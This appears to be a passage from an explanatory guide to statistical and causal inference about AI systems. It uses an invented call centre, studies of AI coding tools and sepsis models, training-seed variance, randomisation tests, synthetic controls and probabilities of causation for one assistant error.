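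Two later methods let the treated group be noisier than the others, up to a limit that the researcher chooses. Both need enough data within each group for its estimate to be roughly normal. Hagemann (2020), in *Inference with a single treated cluster*, offers a test that becomes available with about 10 untreated clusters at the 0.10 threshold, 15 at 0.05 and 20 at 0.01. Lau and Li (2025), in *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test*, need only two. They divide the gap between the treated cluster's change and the average change in the *m* untreated clusters by the standard deviation of those untreated changes. For most conventional thresholds, the result counts as significant if it exceeds

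√(ρ² + 1/m) × t,

where t is the usual critical value with m − 1 degrees of freedom, and ρ (rho) is the largest ratio the researcher will allow between the treated cluster's standard deviation and that of any untreated cluster.

To apply this to the call centre, suppose that nine similar centres run by other agencies supply their figures. Their monthly complaints fell by 5 on average, and the standard deviation of the nine changes is 10. The managers' centre fell by 30, so the gap is 25, or 2.5 standard deviations. If the managers assume that their centre is no noisier than any of the nine (ρ = 1), the critical value is 2.43 and the result is just significant. If their centre could be twice as noisy, the critical value is 4.68 and the result is not significant. Significance is lost once ρ exceeds about 1.03, which means the managers' centre need only be about 3 per cent noisier than the steadiest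 of the other nine. Hagemann suggests reporting this breaking point, as do Lau and Li, so that readers can judge whether the assumption is believable, which it probably isn't here.

With only two comparison centres, the gap would have to exceed 15 standard deviations, so a valid test may still have almost no chance of detecting an effect. Even with unlimited comparison centres and ρ = 1, the gap would have to exceed about 2 standard deviations, because the treated centre's own noise remains.

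Both methods also assume that the clusters are independent and that the untreated ones share the same underlying change. Call centres in neighbouring towns might not be independent. Alvarez and Ferman (2020), in *Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Units and Spatial Correlation*, show that some existing methods for many untreated units remain valid under weak dependence between units when only one unit is treated, but may fail when more than one is treated.

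Even a clearly significant result would not separate the assistant from the other three changes unless the comparison centres had made those changes too.

### A software company told to double its output

A company with hundreds of developers provides a large sample for some claims, and a study from July 2026 shows where that sample stops being useful. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineering productivity within twelve months through AI. The company measured progress in merged *pull requests*, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for review before they become part of the product. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull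 requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

That ratio comes from a before-and-after comparison of one company, so it has the same weakness as the call centre's fall from 120 to 90. Three generations of Anthropic's models came out during the study. Monthly spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The company also handed much of its code review to AI, and the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. To check their estimates of what each new model contributed, the researchers added a fictitious release in August 2025, when no new model had come out. It appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. They concluded that they could not separate the effects of the releases from the general rise in AI use.

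However, developers began using AI tools at different times, which allowed a better comparison. According to the usage logs, 451 of the 564 developers with at least three active months adopted an AI tool, and the other 113 never did. The researchers compared each adopter's output with that person's earlier output and with colleagues' output in the same month. Any effect of the mandate, a holiday or a new model cancels out to the extent that it was the same for everyone.

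| Estimate | Pull requests, as a multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Whole company, April 2026 against early 2025 | 2.09 |
| Adoption plus accumulated use, at the level of use in April 2026 (main estimate) | 1.46 |
| Average effect of adoption over all later months | 1.22 |
| Average effect, using only colleagues who had not yet adopted as the comparison | 1.14 or 1.18, depending on the method |

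Neither figure in the last row meets the 0.05 threshold. He and colleagues think these two methods understate an effect that grows with use, because they attribute the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 to the calendar and none of it to AI. They may be right, but data from one company cannot show how much of the rise is due to AI, because there is no second company without AI to compare it with over the same months. Most of the main estimate comes from accumulated use, and productive developers also accumulate use faster, so the researchers treat that part as an association and trust its direction more than its size.

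The comparison also assumes that adopters would have followed the same trend as their colleagues if they had not adopted. Output was flat in the months before adoption, which supports this, though the keenest developers may have changed other habits in the month they began using AI. The two groups were also not fully separate, since 36 of the 113 supposed non-adopters had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as made by AI. This probably makes the estimated effect too small. But the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, and if reviewing them took time from developers who did not use AI, the comparison would overstate AI's benefit.

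The study gives fairly good evidence that developers at this company opened more pull requests because they adopted AI, though how many more is uncertain. It provides only one observation of whether a mandate to double output works. As He and colleagues note, budgets, training, review policy and the way the company communicated the mandate were the same for every developer, so researchers can estimate their effects only by comparing companies.

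The researchers first described their results as an "upper envelope", and in a revised version as an "upper bound", because the company was close to ideal for the purpose. It was young and keen on AI, did not cap spending on AI tools and had many new code repositories. Adoption raised output by about 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. It is reasonable to expect a smaller gain at a company with old code and a tight budget. But the researchers based the upper bound on their judgement of how favourable the conditions were, not on a calculation from a sample of companies, so another company could exceed it.

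Favourable conditions can also be part of the cause. Shadish and colleagues describe Endostatin, a drug that shrank tumours in a Boston laboratory in the 1990s. Other researchers could not reproduce the effect, even with supplies from Boston, until they travelled there and learned how to store, handle and inject the drug. More experiments in Boston would have measured the effect more precisely but would not have revealed that it depended on the laboratory's technique, because that technique never varied. Similarly, data from 802 developers with unlimited AI budgets cannot show what the tools would do under a limited budget.

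### One trained model and the method that produced it

Evaluators can collect thousands of replies from an AI model overnight, which makes it easy to mistake a claim about that one model for a claim about how to train models. Random numbers set a model's initial weights (the values that training adjusts) and the order of the training examples. A program generates these numbers from a starting value called a *seed*, so retraining with another seed produces a different model.

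Suppose a laboratory trains one model with its usual method and another with a new method, then tests each on 10,000 questions of the same kind. The first gets 71 per cent right and the second 74 per cent. The standard error of the difference is about 0.6 percentage points, so the second model is almost certainly better at such questions. But suppose retraining with another seed typically moves a model's score by 2 points. Two models trained by the same method would then typically differ by about 2.8 points, so a gap of 3 points is weak evidence that the new method is better. Testing each model on a million questions would not change this. Training five models with each method would reduce the standard error to about 1.3 points, and a 3-point difference between the two averages would be more than twice that.

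Hermann and colleagues make the same point by distinguishing *fixed* factors from *random* ones. The training method is a fixed factor, because the researcher wants to compare specific methods. The seed and the dataset are random factors, which the researcher samples from many possibilities and wants to generalise over. Hermann and colleagues advise matching the random factors where possible, so that both methods use the same seeds and the same divisions of the data. In their example, two models average 51 and 41 per cent accuracy over five repetitions. The p-value is 0.53 if the repetitions are unmatched, but 0.003 if the same ten scores come in matched pairs, with the first model ahead by 5 to 15 points in every pair.

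Researchers have retrained language models to study this variation since at least *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a set of reproductions of Google's BERT for checking how robust findings about it are. *PolyPythias* (2025) did the same for Pythia, a family of research models. It added 45 training runs, giving ten seeds at each of five model sizes, and compared how the models performed on tasks, how they represented language internally and how their weights developed. The results were largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

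This suggests that a single training run is often a fair guide to a method's typical performance. It is a much worse guide to exceptions, which may matter more for safety. If one seed in ten produces an abnormal model, a laboratory that trains once will miss the problem nine times out of ten. Training ten models would reveal the problem about 65 per cent of the time. Even ten normal models would not rule out a common problem. If 26 per cent of seeds produced an abnormal model, all ten would still be normal about 5 per cent of the time.

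Thousands of replies are, however, the right evidence for an agency that only wants to know whether the particular model it bought answers correctly, because its claim is about that model. When the supplier replaces the model with a newly trained one, the old replies no longer measure the system in use.

Few developers will train a large model from scratch ten times. A cheaper approach is to repeat only the later stages of training from one pre-trained model, using different seeds. This shows how much the results of those stages vary, but the resulting models form a cluster because they share a starting point. If half of the variance in some behaviour comes from pre-training, the design effect for ten such models is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. For a claim about the whole training process, the ten models then provide less evidence than two independently trained models would.

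## Can varying or timing the use of one system produce a valid statistical test?

The managers cannot separate the assistant's effect from those of the other three changes using the call centre's existing records, but they can collect better records because they decide who uses the assistant and when. According to Shadish and colleagues, all experiments involve deliberately varying something to see what happens to something else later. Suppose the agency keeps the ten new staff, the simpler form and the new recording rule, and now varies only the assistant. Those three changes are then in place whether the assistant is on or off, so they cannot explain a difference in results between the two conditions.

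### Randomising staff or callers

The agency could draw lots to decide which twenty of forty call handlers use the assistant. It could also have the telephone system decide at random, for each call, whether the handler gets to use it. Randomising calls gives thousands of units instead of forty, but it works only if handlers can change how they work from one call to the next.

Staff should not choose when to use the system. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (2026), Stanford physicians decided for each patient whether to use an AI tool that drafts notes from a recorded conversation. If they tended to use it for long, complicated consultations, it could appear to slow them down even if it saved time. A lottery removes this problem, provided the analysts group people by what the lottery assigned them, even if some did something else.

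*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind at the University of California, San Diego, on the treatment of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. US hospitals report how often they follow a 63-step standard for treating sepsis, but the San Diego hospitals had to report only 20 cases a month. Physicians heard about their own cases three or four months later, if at all. When emergency patients with severe sepsis were discharged, the researchers used Meta's language model Llama 3.1 to check from their records whether their care had met the standard. They randomly assigned 33 emergency physicians to receive prompt feedback by email and 33 to continue as before.

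Between December 2024 and July 2025, the two groups treated 301 patients to whom the standard applied. Care met the standard for 82.9 per cent of patients in the feedback group and 70.1 per cent in the other group. After allowing for possible similarities among patients of the same physician, the researchers estimated a difference of 13.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.5 to 23.4. They found no significant difference in deaths or admissions to intensive care, but the trial was too small to detect a realistic difference in deaths.

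Most of the gain in compliance came from one step, a large infusion of fluid. Physicians can also satisfy that step by documenting a good reason for giving less, so the feedback may have improved their notes more than their treatment, as Boussina and colleagues acknowledge. The feedback also involved more than the language model. Three experts checked the model's verdicts, and physicians whose care fell short sometimes got a telephone call from the head of the sepsis programme. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the feedback as a whole raised compliance, but no evidence of how much the language model contributed.

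The feedback group had 180 patients and the other group had 121, a difference the researchers attributed to shift patterns and physicians leaving. A physician who rated the trial for KT+, a McMaster University service, suspected that physicians who knew their group might have selected patients differently.

Randomising within one organisation also risks *spillover*, where one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. At one of the two San Diego departments, supervised trainee doctors provided over 95 per cent of the care. A trainee who learned a habit from a physician in the feedback group could have taken it to a shift with a physician in the other group, which would have made the difference between the groups look smaller.

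Spillover can also make a useless system look useful. Suppose the call centre receives 90 complaints a month, 45 about handlers with the assistant and 45 about handlers without it, and the assistant does not improve anyone's answers. If handlers with the assistant start passing their hardest callers to colleagues without it, five complaints may move with those callers. The group with the assistant would then have 40 complaints and the other group 50, although the centre still receives 90.

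One remedy for spillover is to randomise whole teams or shifts that rarely deal with each other, though this leaves fewer units to compare. Another is to vary how many handlers have the assistant. If nobody has it in some randomly chosen weeks and half the staff have it in others, the managers can compare the handlers without the assistant across the two kinds of week, and any difference beyond chance is spillover.

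### Switching the whole system on and off

The managers' question is about the centre as a whole, so the agency could switch the assistant on and off for everyone. Doctors do something similar in single-patient trials, in which one patient takes a drug in some periods and a placebo in others, in random order. Psychologists call such studies single-case experiments. For the call centre, the unit would be a week.

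The managers can then use a *randomisation test*, which compares the observed result with the results under every other assignment that chance could have produced. Suppose they draw two of four weeks for the assistant and get weeks 2 and 3. Complaints in the four weeks are 26, 20, 19 and 27, so the average is 19.5 with the assistant and 26.5 without it. If the assistant has no effect at all, each week would have had the same number of complaints whichever weeks they had drawn. The managers can therefore calculate the difference that each possible draw would have shown:

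| Weeks with the assistant | Average with | Average without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 23 | 23 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 22.5 | 23.5 | −1 |
| 1 and 4 | 26.5 | 19.5 | +7 |
| 2 and 3 (the actual draw) | 19.5 | 26.5 | −7 |
| 2 and 4 | 23.5 | 22.5 | +1 |
| 3 and 4 | 23 | 23 | 0 |

Only one of the six equally likely draws gives a fall as large as 7, so the one-sided p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. No set of results from four weeks could give a smaller one. With twelve weeks and six of them drawn for the assistant, there are

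12! / (6! × 6!) = 924

possible draws. If the actual draw shows the largest fall of all, the p-value is 1/924, or about 0.001. If 30 of the 924 draws would have shown a fall at least as large as the actual one, it is 30/924, or 0.03.

The smallest possible p-value depends on what the agency draws by lot.

| What the agency draws by lot | Possible assignments | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
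| Six of twelve weeks | 924 | 0.001 |
| The order within each of six pairs of weeks | 64 | 0.016 |
| One start date out of twelve | 12 | 0.083 |
| Nothing, because the managers choose the date | 1 | 1 |

Choosing the assistant's six weeks entirely at random could put most of them in a quiet holiday period. Pairing neighbouring weeks and tossing a coin to decide which week in each pair uses the assistant prevents this, but reduces the number of possible assignments to 2⁶ = 64. Eight pairs would give 256 assignments and a smallest possible p-value of 0.004, which meets even the 0.005 threshold that some researchers recommend for AI trials.

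*A Randomized Case Series Approach to Testing Efficacy of Interventions*, a paper about therapy for autistic children who speak very little, calls schedules that switch back and forth *alternating designs*. In a *phase design*, all the measurements without the intervention come before all the measurements with it. This suits an intervention that nobody can undo, such as a training course. But if the agency draws one start date out of twelve, the smallest possible p-value is 1/12, or about 0.083, so no result can reach the 0.05 threshold. Adding a second call centre with its own draw would give 12 × 12 = 144 combinations and a smallest p-value of 0.007.

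The calculation is valid only if the agency drew lots and settled the rules beforehand. In a worked example with 24 measurements, *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research* stresses that researchers must fix the number of measurements in advance. The example also requires at least three measurements in each phase. In the procedures described in *Type I error rates and power of two randomization test procedures*, researchers also set such constraints before drawing the moments of change. If the managers redraw until they get a convenient schedule, or extend the trial until the result looks good, the list of 924 draws no longer describes what could have happened. They must also decide in advance whether to look only for a fall in complaints. If a rise would also count as a finding, the smallest possible p-value doubles, to 0.031 for six pairs.

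An ordinary t-test would be less suitable because it assumes that results from different weeks are independent. Analysts can model the relationship between successive measurements, but according to *Power of a randomization test*, this takes many more measurements than such experiments usually provide. The randomisation test avoids the problem because its probabilities come from the random draw, not from assumptions about the weeks.

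The trial still needs enough data to detect a real effect. If monthly totals have a standard deviation of 10, as in the earlier example, and weeks are independent, weekly totals have a standard deviation of about 4.8. A twelve-week trial would then have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 32 complaints a month, which is more than the whole fall the managers want to explain. If the assistant prevents 15 complaints a month, the trial would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it. To raise that chance to 80 per cent, the agency would need to keep switching the assistant on and off for about a year.

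### Carry-over, learning and model updates

Switching a system on and off works best when its effect starts and stops with it. But a wrong answer on Friday may produce a complaint on Monday, when the assistant is already off, which is called *carry-over*. Suppose the assistant prevents six complaints for every week of use, three in the same week and three in the next. Weeks with and without the assistant then both benefit from earlier use, so comparing them shows a difference of only about three complaints.

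Carry-over can hide a real effect and makes the estimate of its size wrong, but it does not create false positives in the randomisation test, because an assistant with no effect has nothing to carry over. The agency could leave out the first days after each switch, or use longer periods, though it would then have fewer of them. Analysts can also choose a test statistic to suit the expected pattern of the effect. *Testing delayed, gradual, and temporary treatment effects in randomized single-case experiments* extends the method to effects that arrive late, build up slowly or fade.

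Staff learning is a more lasting kind of carry-over. Handlers may memorise the assistant's best explanations and keep using them after it is switched off, so that by the third month the two conditions hardly differ. Handlers can also come to rely on the assistant and struggle without it. Their performance in the weeks without it would then be worse than before it was introduced, and the comparison would overstate the assistant's benefit. A phase design or a comparison between separate groups of staff is usually better when people learn quickly.

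Suppliers of AI services can also change a model without telling their customers. If a new version arrives in week 7, the average for the weeks with the assistant combines results from two versions. The randomisation test can still show that the assistant had some effect, but the estimate may describe neither version. In a phase design, an update in the middle of the later phase could look like a delayed effect. The agency can ask for a fixed version and record which version answers each call, but the rest of the system can still change. The San Diego researchers used a single release of Llama throughout their trial but improved the system around it as experts reviewed cases, so their 13-point estimate averages over several versions of that system.

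### Projecting the earlier trend

Often the organisation has already introduced the system everywhere, without randomising its use. The analyst can then use an *interrupted time series*. This involves fitting a model of the outcome's level, trend and seasonal pattern to the period before the change, projecting it forward to predict the outcome without the system, and subtracting that prediction from the actual outcome.

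Earlier history matters because averages can hide a trend. If the call centre's complaints had been falling by 5 a month all year, the average for the last six months would be 30 lower (6 × 5) than the average for the first six. The fall from 120 to 90 would then have happened without any of the four changes. If complaints had been flat before the changes, the same two averages would indicate a sudden drop.

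Six earlier months are not enough to distinguish these possibilities with confidence. If monthly totals have a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of the gap between the later average and the projected trend is about 15, compared with 5.8 for the simple difference between the two averages. The managers also can't estimate the season's effect, because the earlier and later months fall in different halves of the year. Several years of monthly figures would help with both problems.

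More history would not separate the effects of changes made at the same time. *An Experimental Template for Case Study Research* (Gerring and McDermott, 2007) compares studying one case through time to an experiment without a control group. For the call centre, even a perfect projection would give only the combined effect of all four changes.

An outcome that the system should not affect can provide a partial check. Suppose the agency has a postal team that does not use the assistant but follows the same new recording rule. If complaints about that team fell from 48 to 44 a month when the rule changed, the rule may have reduced recorded complaints by a twelfth. A twelfth of the call centre's 120 complaints is 10, which would leave a fall of 20 to be explained by the other three changes. This reasoning assumes that the rule affects both kinds of complaint equally, that nothing else changed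 for the postal team and that the assistant does not affect its work indirectly. The comparison also can't show the effect of the new staff if they answer only telephones.

### The San Diego sepsis alert

Before the feedback trial, the San Diego hospitals had used an interrupted time series to evaluate COMPOSER, a deep-learning model that predicts from a patient's records whether sepsis will begin in the next four hours. When the risk was high, nurses opening the patient's record saw an alert and could notify a physician. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,217 patients with sepsis in two emergency departments. Of these, 5,065 arrived during the 705 days before the alerts began on 7 December 2022, and 1,152 during the 145 days after.

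The researchers used a Bayesian structural time-series model, which in simplified form is

death rate in month t = level in month t + effects of patient mix, season and other covariates + noise.

In the model, the level can drift from month to month along a trend that may also change. The covariates included age, other illnesses, the severity of organ damage, Covid infection and how busy the departments were. The analysts fitted the model to the earlier months and used it to predict what the death rate would have been from December to April without the alerts.

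| In-hospital deaths among sepsis patients | Rate |
|---|---|
| Before the alerts | 10.3 per cent |
| After the alerts, predicted without them | 11.4 per cent (95 per cent interval 9.8 to 13.0) |
| After the alerts, observed | 9.5 per cent |

The estimated effect was a reduction in mortality of 1.9 percentage points, with an interval from 0.3 to 3.5, or about 22 lives saved in five months. The share of patients who received all the recommended early care was 53.4 per cent, compared with a predicted 48.4.

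Of the 1.9 points, 0.8 come from the observed fall in the death rate and 1.1 from the model's prediction that the rate would otherwise have risen. The observed fall is less than one standard error, so without the prediction there would be little evidence of an effect. A rise was plausible, because the later period fell mostly in winter, when sepsis patients tend to do worse. But the model estimated the seasonal pattern from less than two years of data, all of it during the Covid pandemic. It also had only about 23 earlier monthly values for nine covariates, counting season and local trends, so the prediction depended partly on the prior used to select covariates.

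The study had no comparison hospital because all of the health system's emergency departments used the model. Boussina and colleagues say that no other quality-improvement project ran at the same time, which removes one obvious alternative explanation. However, preparation for the alerts included about six months of staff surveys and teaching, and the teaching continued after the alerts began. The estimate therefore combines the effects of the software, the training and the extra attention to sepsis. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues add in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* (2024) that staff may have worked differently because they knew the researchers were observing them, and that this effect might wear off.

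The researchers looked for a mechanism and found that patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses answered an alert by saying they would notify a physician. But the association was almost as strong when nurses answered that treatment or tests were already in progress. The alert can hardly have started care that was already under way, so some of the association probably arose because obviously ill patients were treated sooner regardless of the alert.

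The study's definition of sepsis raises a further doubt. Patients counted as having sepsis only if they showed signs of organ damage and doctors had ordered a blood culture and given them antibiotics for at least four days. If the alerts led doctors to test and treat more borderline patients, the death rate would fall because the group included more mild cases, much as the call centre's new recording rule could change its complaint figures. The departments recorded 11 per cent more sepsis patients per day after the alerts began. Multiplying the number of patients per day by the death rate gives roughly 0.74 sepsis deaths a day before the alerts and 0.75 after. A winter rise in cases could explain this equally well, and patients' severity scores at the onset of sepsis were similar in both periods, which is evidence against a large shift towards milder cases.

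Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, which serves many poorer patients. The other treats more complex cases, and Kwong and colleagues suggest that its patients' other illnesses may have limited the benefit of earlier treatment. The effects may also have been the same at both hospitals, since a significant result at only one does not prove that the effects differed.

In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review of nine AI systems in clinical use, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) rate the San Diego study as having a moderate risk of bias. They credit its adjustments for patient mix and season but think other, unmeasured changes could plausibly explain the result. They give the same rating to a study of a different warning system that 19 hospitals introduced at different times. That study could compare hospitals with and without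 the system in the same months, but better-prepared hospitals may have started first. Choosing the order at random would have removed that objection. The two San Diego hospitals could also have tossed a coin to decide which started first. This would have improved the comparison, but two hospitals are too few to give a useful p-value.

Nobody can now add a control group to the 2022 rollout. In 2025, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* described a successor to COMPOSER in which a language model reads the clinical notes when the original model's prediction is uncertain. The successor predicted sepsis about as well in live use as on past records. This result helps in deciding whether to rely on the successor's alerts, but it does not show whether the original alerts saved lives.

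### Building a comparison from other organisations

When no single organisation is a suitable comparison, an analyst can sometimes build one from several. The *synthetic control* method takes a weighted average of organisations that did not introduce the system, choosing weights that make the average closely follow the treated organisation before the change. The weights are usually zero or positive and add up to one.

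Suppose three other call centres had averages of 140, 110 and 85 complaints a month in the first six months. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give

0.5 × 140 + 0.3 × 110 + 0.2 × 85 = 120,

which matches the managers' centre. If the three centres then averaged 130, 106 and 81, the same weights give 113. The estimated effect of the changes is 90 − 113 = −23, because 7 of the 30 fewer complaints also disappeared from the synthetic centre.

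Many other sets of weights would match a single average. A convincing synthetic control follows the treated organisation's ups and downs over a long period before treatment. With only six earlier months and a dozen possible comparison centres, the weights could fit the noise almost perfectly and predict the later months badly, just as a regression with too many variables overfits. If the managers' centre had more complaints than any other, no weighted average of the others could match it.

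To judge whether −23 is unusual, the analyst runs a *placebo test*. For each comparison centre in turn, the analyst pretends that it introduced the assistant, builds a synthetic version of it from the others and measures the later gap. Some centres are hard to imitate even in the earlier period, so analysts often divide each later gap by the earlier mismatch. They then rank the real gap among the placebo gaps. With J comparison organisations there are J + 1 gaps in total, so the p-value cannot be smaller than

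1/(J + 1).

With nine comparison centres, the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, however large the effect. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 centres, and reaching 0.005 takes 199. These p-values can be interpreted exactly like those from a randomisation test only if every organisation was equally likely to adopt the system. Organisations usually adopt AI because they have more money, keener managers or a worse problem to solve, so it is safer to treat the ranking as a description of how unusual the result is.

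The comparison organisations must also remain without the system. If some of them start using a similar assistant, the synthetic centre improves too and the estimated effect shrinks. Organisations that use no AI are becoming harder to find as adoption spreads. Like the other comparisons with untreated sites, a synthetic control cannot separate the assistant's effect from the effects of the managers' other three changes.

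### Where and when a significant result applies

If the managers run the twelve-week trial and get a p-value of 0.001, they have strong evidence that the assistant affected complaints in their centre during those weeks. *Testing delayed, gradual, and temporary treatment effects in randomized single-case experiments* calls this a tentative causal inference based on the design, as distinct from an inference about a population. The agency drew lots only among the weeks of one trial, so its centre is not a random sample of all call centres, and those weeks are not a random sample of future weeks. The effect could differ in busier months or with a later version of the model.

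The trial would measure the assistant's effect with the other three changes already in place, which is what the managers need to know when deciding whether to keep it. It would not show how much of the original fall of 30 each of the four changes caused. If the assistant can read only the simpler form, an equally careful trial at an agency that still uses the old form could find no effect.

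## Can re-running an AI system show what caused one failure?

Suppose the assistant at the invented call centre promises a caller a refund that the agency does not offer. The managers suspect a line in its system prompt, "Resolve every problem in the first call." Switching the assistant on and off for twelve weeks could show how it affects complaints, but not whether this line led to this promise. Because the agency has stored the conversation, the managers can run it again with and without the line.

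### What a stored model makes possible

Nobody can observe the same unit both with and without a treatment. For example, a pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot spend the same year on the old one. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the *fundamental problem of causal inference*.

He described two ways around it, both of which depend on assumptions that researchers usually cannot test. The statistical solution is to estimate the average effect over many units, as in the trial of forty call centres. The scientific solution is to expose the same unit to one condition and then the other, assuming that the timing makes no difference and that the first exposure does not affect the result of the second. Most people would accept those assumptions for a light switch, but if the light had been flickering for no apparent reason, flicking the switch once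 would prove little.

A stored AI model suits the scientific solution unusually well. Its weights stay the same between runs, and engineers can restore its prompt, earlier messages and saved memory, so nothing carries over from one run to the next. They can then delete one line and keep everything else the same, which they call an *ablation*.

But they can restore only the software. The caller can't hear the offer for the first time again, the staff may work differently now, and the websites the assistant consulted may have changed. Re-running the conversation can therefore help explain why the assistant made the promise, but not why no supervisor noticed it.

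Like the flickering light, a language model can behave differently under the same conditions. It calculates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, and the program usually draws one at random, so the same conversation can end with a false promise in one run and a correct answer in the next. If the assistant answers correctly once without the suspect line, it might have done so with the line too, so the managers need many runs with the line and many without it.

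### How often it happens and whether it happened this time

Suppose 100 re-runs with the line produce 30 false promises and 100 re-runs without it produce 10. The line raises the failure rate by an estimated 20 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 9 to 31. This is strong evidence that the line makes the failure more likely in this conversation. The managers would have to re-run a sample of other conversations to find out what the line does in those.

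The managers still don't know whether the line caused the original false promise, because the assistant sometimes makes such promises without it. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, separate the problem of what tends to follow from an intervention (the effects of causes) from the problem of what produced a past outcome (the causes of effects).

Their example is a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had done so in individual cases. The court was willing to consider the general claim only for the highest dose, 80 milligrams, and found that the two women whose cases it examined closely had not shown that Lipitor caused their diabetes.

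To decide whether to delete the line, the managers need to know only the effect of the cause, which is that deleting it cuts the failure rate from 30 to 10 per cent. To explain the incident to the caller or decide who should pay for it, they need to know the cause of the effect, which means finding out whether the line caused that particular failure. Courts often use a "but for" test, and here that means asking whether the assistant would have answered correctly without the line.

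Even that question must specify the comparison more exactly. Dawid and Musio point out that a patient could compare her 80-milligram dose with 40 milligrams or with no drug, and the answers may differ. Similarly, the managers could delete the line, soften it or replace it with neutral text of the same length.

### The probability that the line was necessary

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the *probability of necessity* as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. For the call centre, it is the probability that a run which failed with the line would have succeeded without it.

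We assume that every run has a definite outcome both with the line and without it, although we only ever see one of the two. We also assume that the original conversation was a typical run with the line, and that the two sets of re-runs differ only in the line. Then 30 of every 100 runs fail with the line and 10 fail without it, but we don't know how many fail both ways.

That number cannot be more than 10, because only 10 runs fail without the line. At least 20 of the 30 failures must therefore be runs that fail only with the line, so the probability of necessity is at least 20/30, or 0.67. It is also possible that no run fails both ways, in which case all 30 failures needed the line and the probability is 1. The two extremes look like this:

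| Type of run | Runs per 100 at the lower extreme | Runs per 100 at the upper extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Fails with the line and without it | 10 | 0 |
| Fails only with the line | 20 | 30 |
| Fails only without the line | 0 | 10 |
| Succeeds both ways | 70 | 60 |
| Probability of necessity | 0.67 | 1 |

In general, the lower bound is

1 − (failure rate without the cause) / (failure rate with the cause),

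or zero if that is negative. Here it is 1 − 0.10/0.30 = 0.67. The upper bound is the success rate without the cause divided by the failure rate with it, or 1 if that is smaller. Here the division gives 3, so the upper bound is 1.

The lower bound on the probability of necessity exceeds one half whenever the cause more than doubles the failure rate. Courts have often treated a doubled risk as showing that a cause was more probable than not. As Dawid and Musio warn, a smaller increase does not rule out that conclusion. If the system fails 30 per cent of the time with the cause and 20 per cent without it, the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1.

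More re-runs would make the two failure rates more precise, but would not narrow the gap between the bounds. With 100 runs of each kind, the true lower bound could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.83 because of sampling error alone. With 10,000 of each kind and the same failure rates, that range would shrink to about 0.64 to 0.69. But each run would still show only one of its two outcomes, so there would be no way to tell from the data how many runs fail both ways, and both columns of the table would fit the results perfectly.

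If the managers assumed that the line never prevents a failure, the third row of the table would be zero and the probability would be exactly 0.67. That is a strong assumption for a language model, because changing one line can alter the probability of every later word. The line might prevent some false promises, for example by leading the assistant to check the refund policy before it replies.

Information about the case can also narrow the range. Suppose the managers had used 100 similar conversations instead of the original, half with angry callers and half with calm ones. With the line, the assistant fails with 30 of the 50 angry callers and none of the calm ones. Without it, the assistant fails with none of the angry callers and 10 of the calm ones. The totals are still 30 and 10. But if the original caller was angry, the estimated probability of necessity is 1, because without the line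 the assistant never failed with an angry caller.

Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit to show that records of people who chose for themselves whether to take a drug can help as well. In a trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 die without it. Those rates alone give a lower bound of only 0.125. The records cover 2,000 other people. Two of the 1,000 who took the drug died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who avoided it. The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 deaths among those who avoided it account for all of them, so the two who took it and died would have survived without it. The same reasoning could apply to an AI feature that users switch on themselves.

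Other researchers have narrowed the bounds with knowledge of how a cause produces its outcome. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) uses information about the steps between cause and outcome, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses incomplete knowledge of how the variables influence one another.

### Repeating the random draws

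Software might seem to let the managers see both outcomes. If they saved the random numbers used in the failed conversation, they could delete the line and run the conversation again with the same numbers. The result would be a definite success or failure. Doing this for many runs would also show how many fail both with and without the line.

The answer depends on how the program turns random numbers into words. Suppose, for simplicity, that a single number between 0 and 1 determines whether the assistant fails, and that two programs both fail with the line when the number is below 0.30. Without the line, the first program fails when the number is below 0.10. A third of its original failures would have happened anyway, so the probability of necessity is 0.67. The second program fails without the line when the number is above 0.90. None of its original failures would have happened without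 the line, so the probability of necessity is 1. Both programs fail 30 per cent of the time with the line and 10 per cent without it.

In a real program, an arbitrary detail such as the order in which it lists the possible words could make this difference. Once the two replies differ by a word, the program uses the remaining random numbers to continue different sentences. Repeating the draws therefore shows what this program would have done with these numbers, but an equally good program might have done something different.

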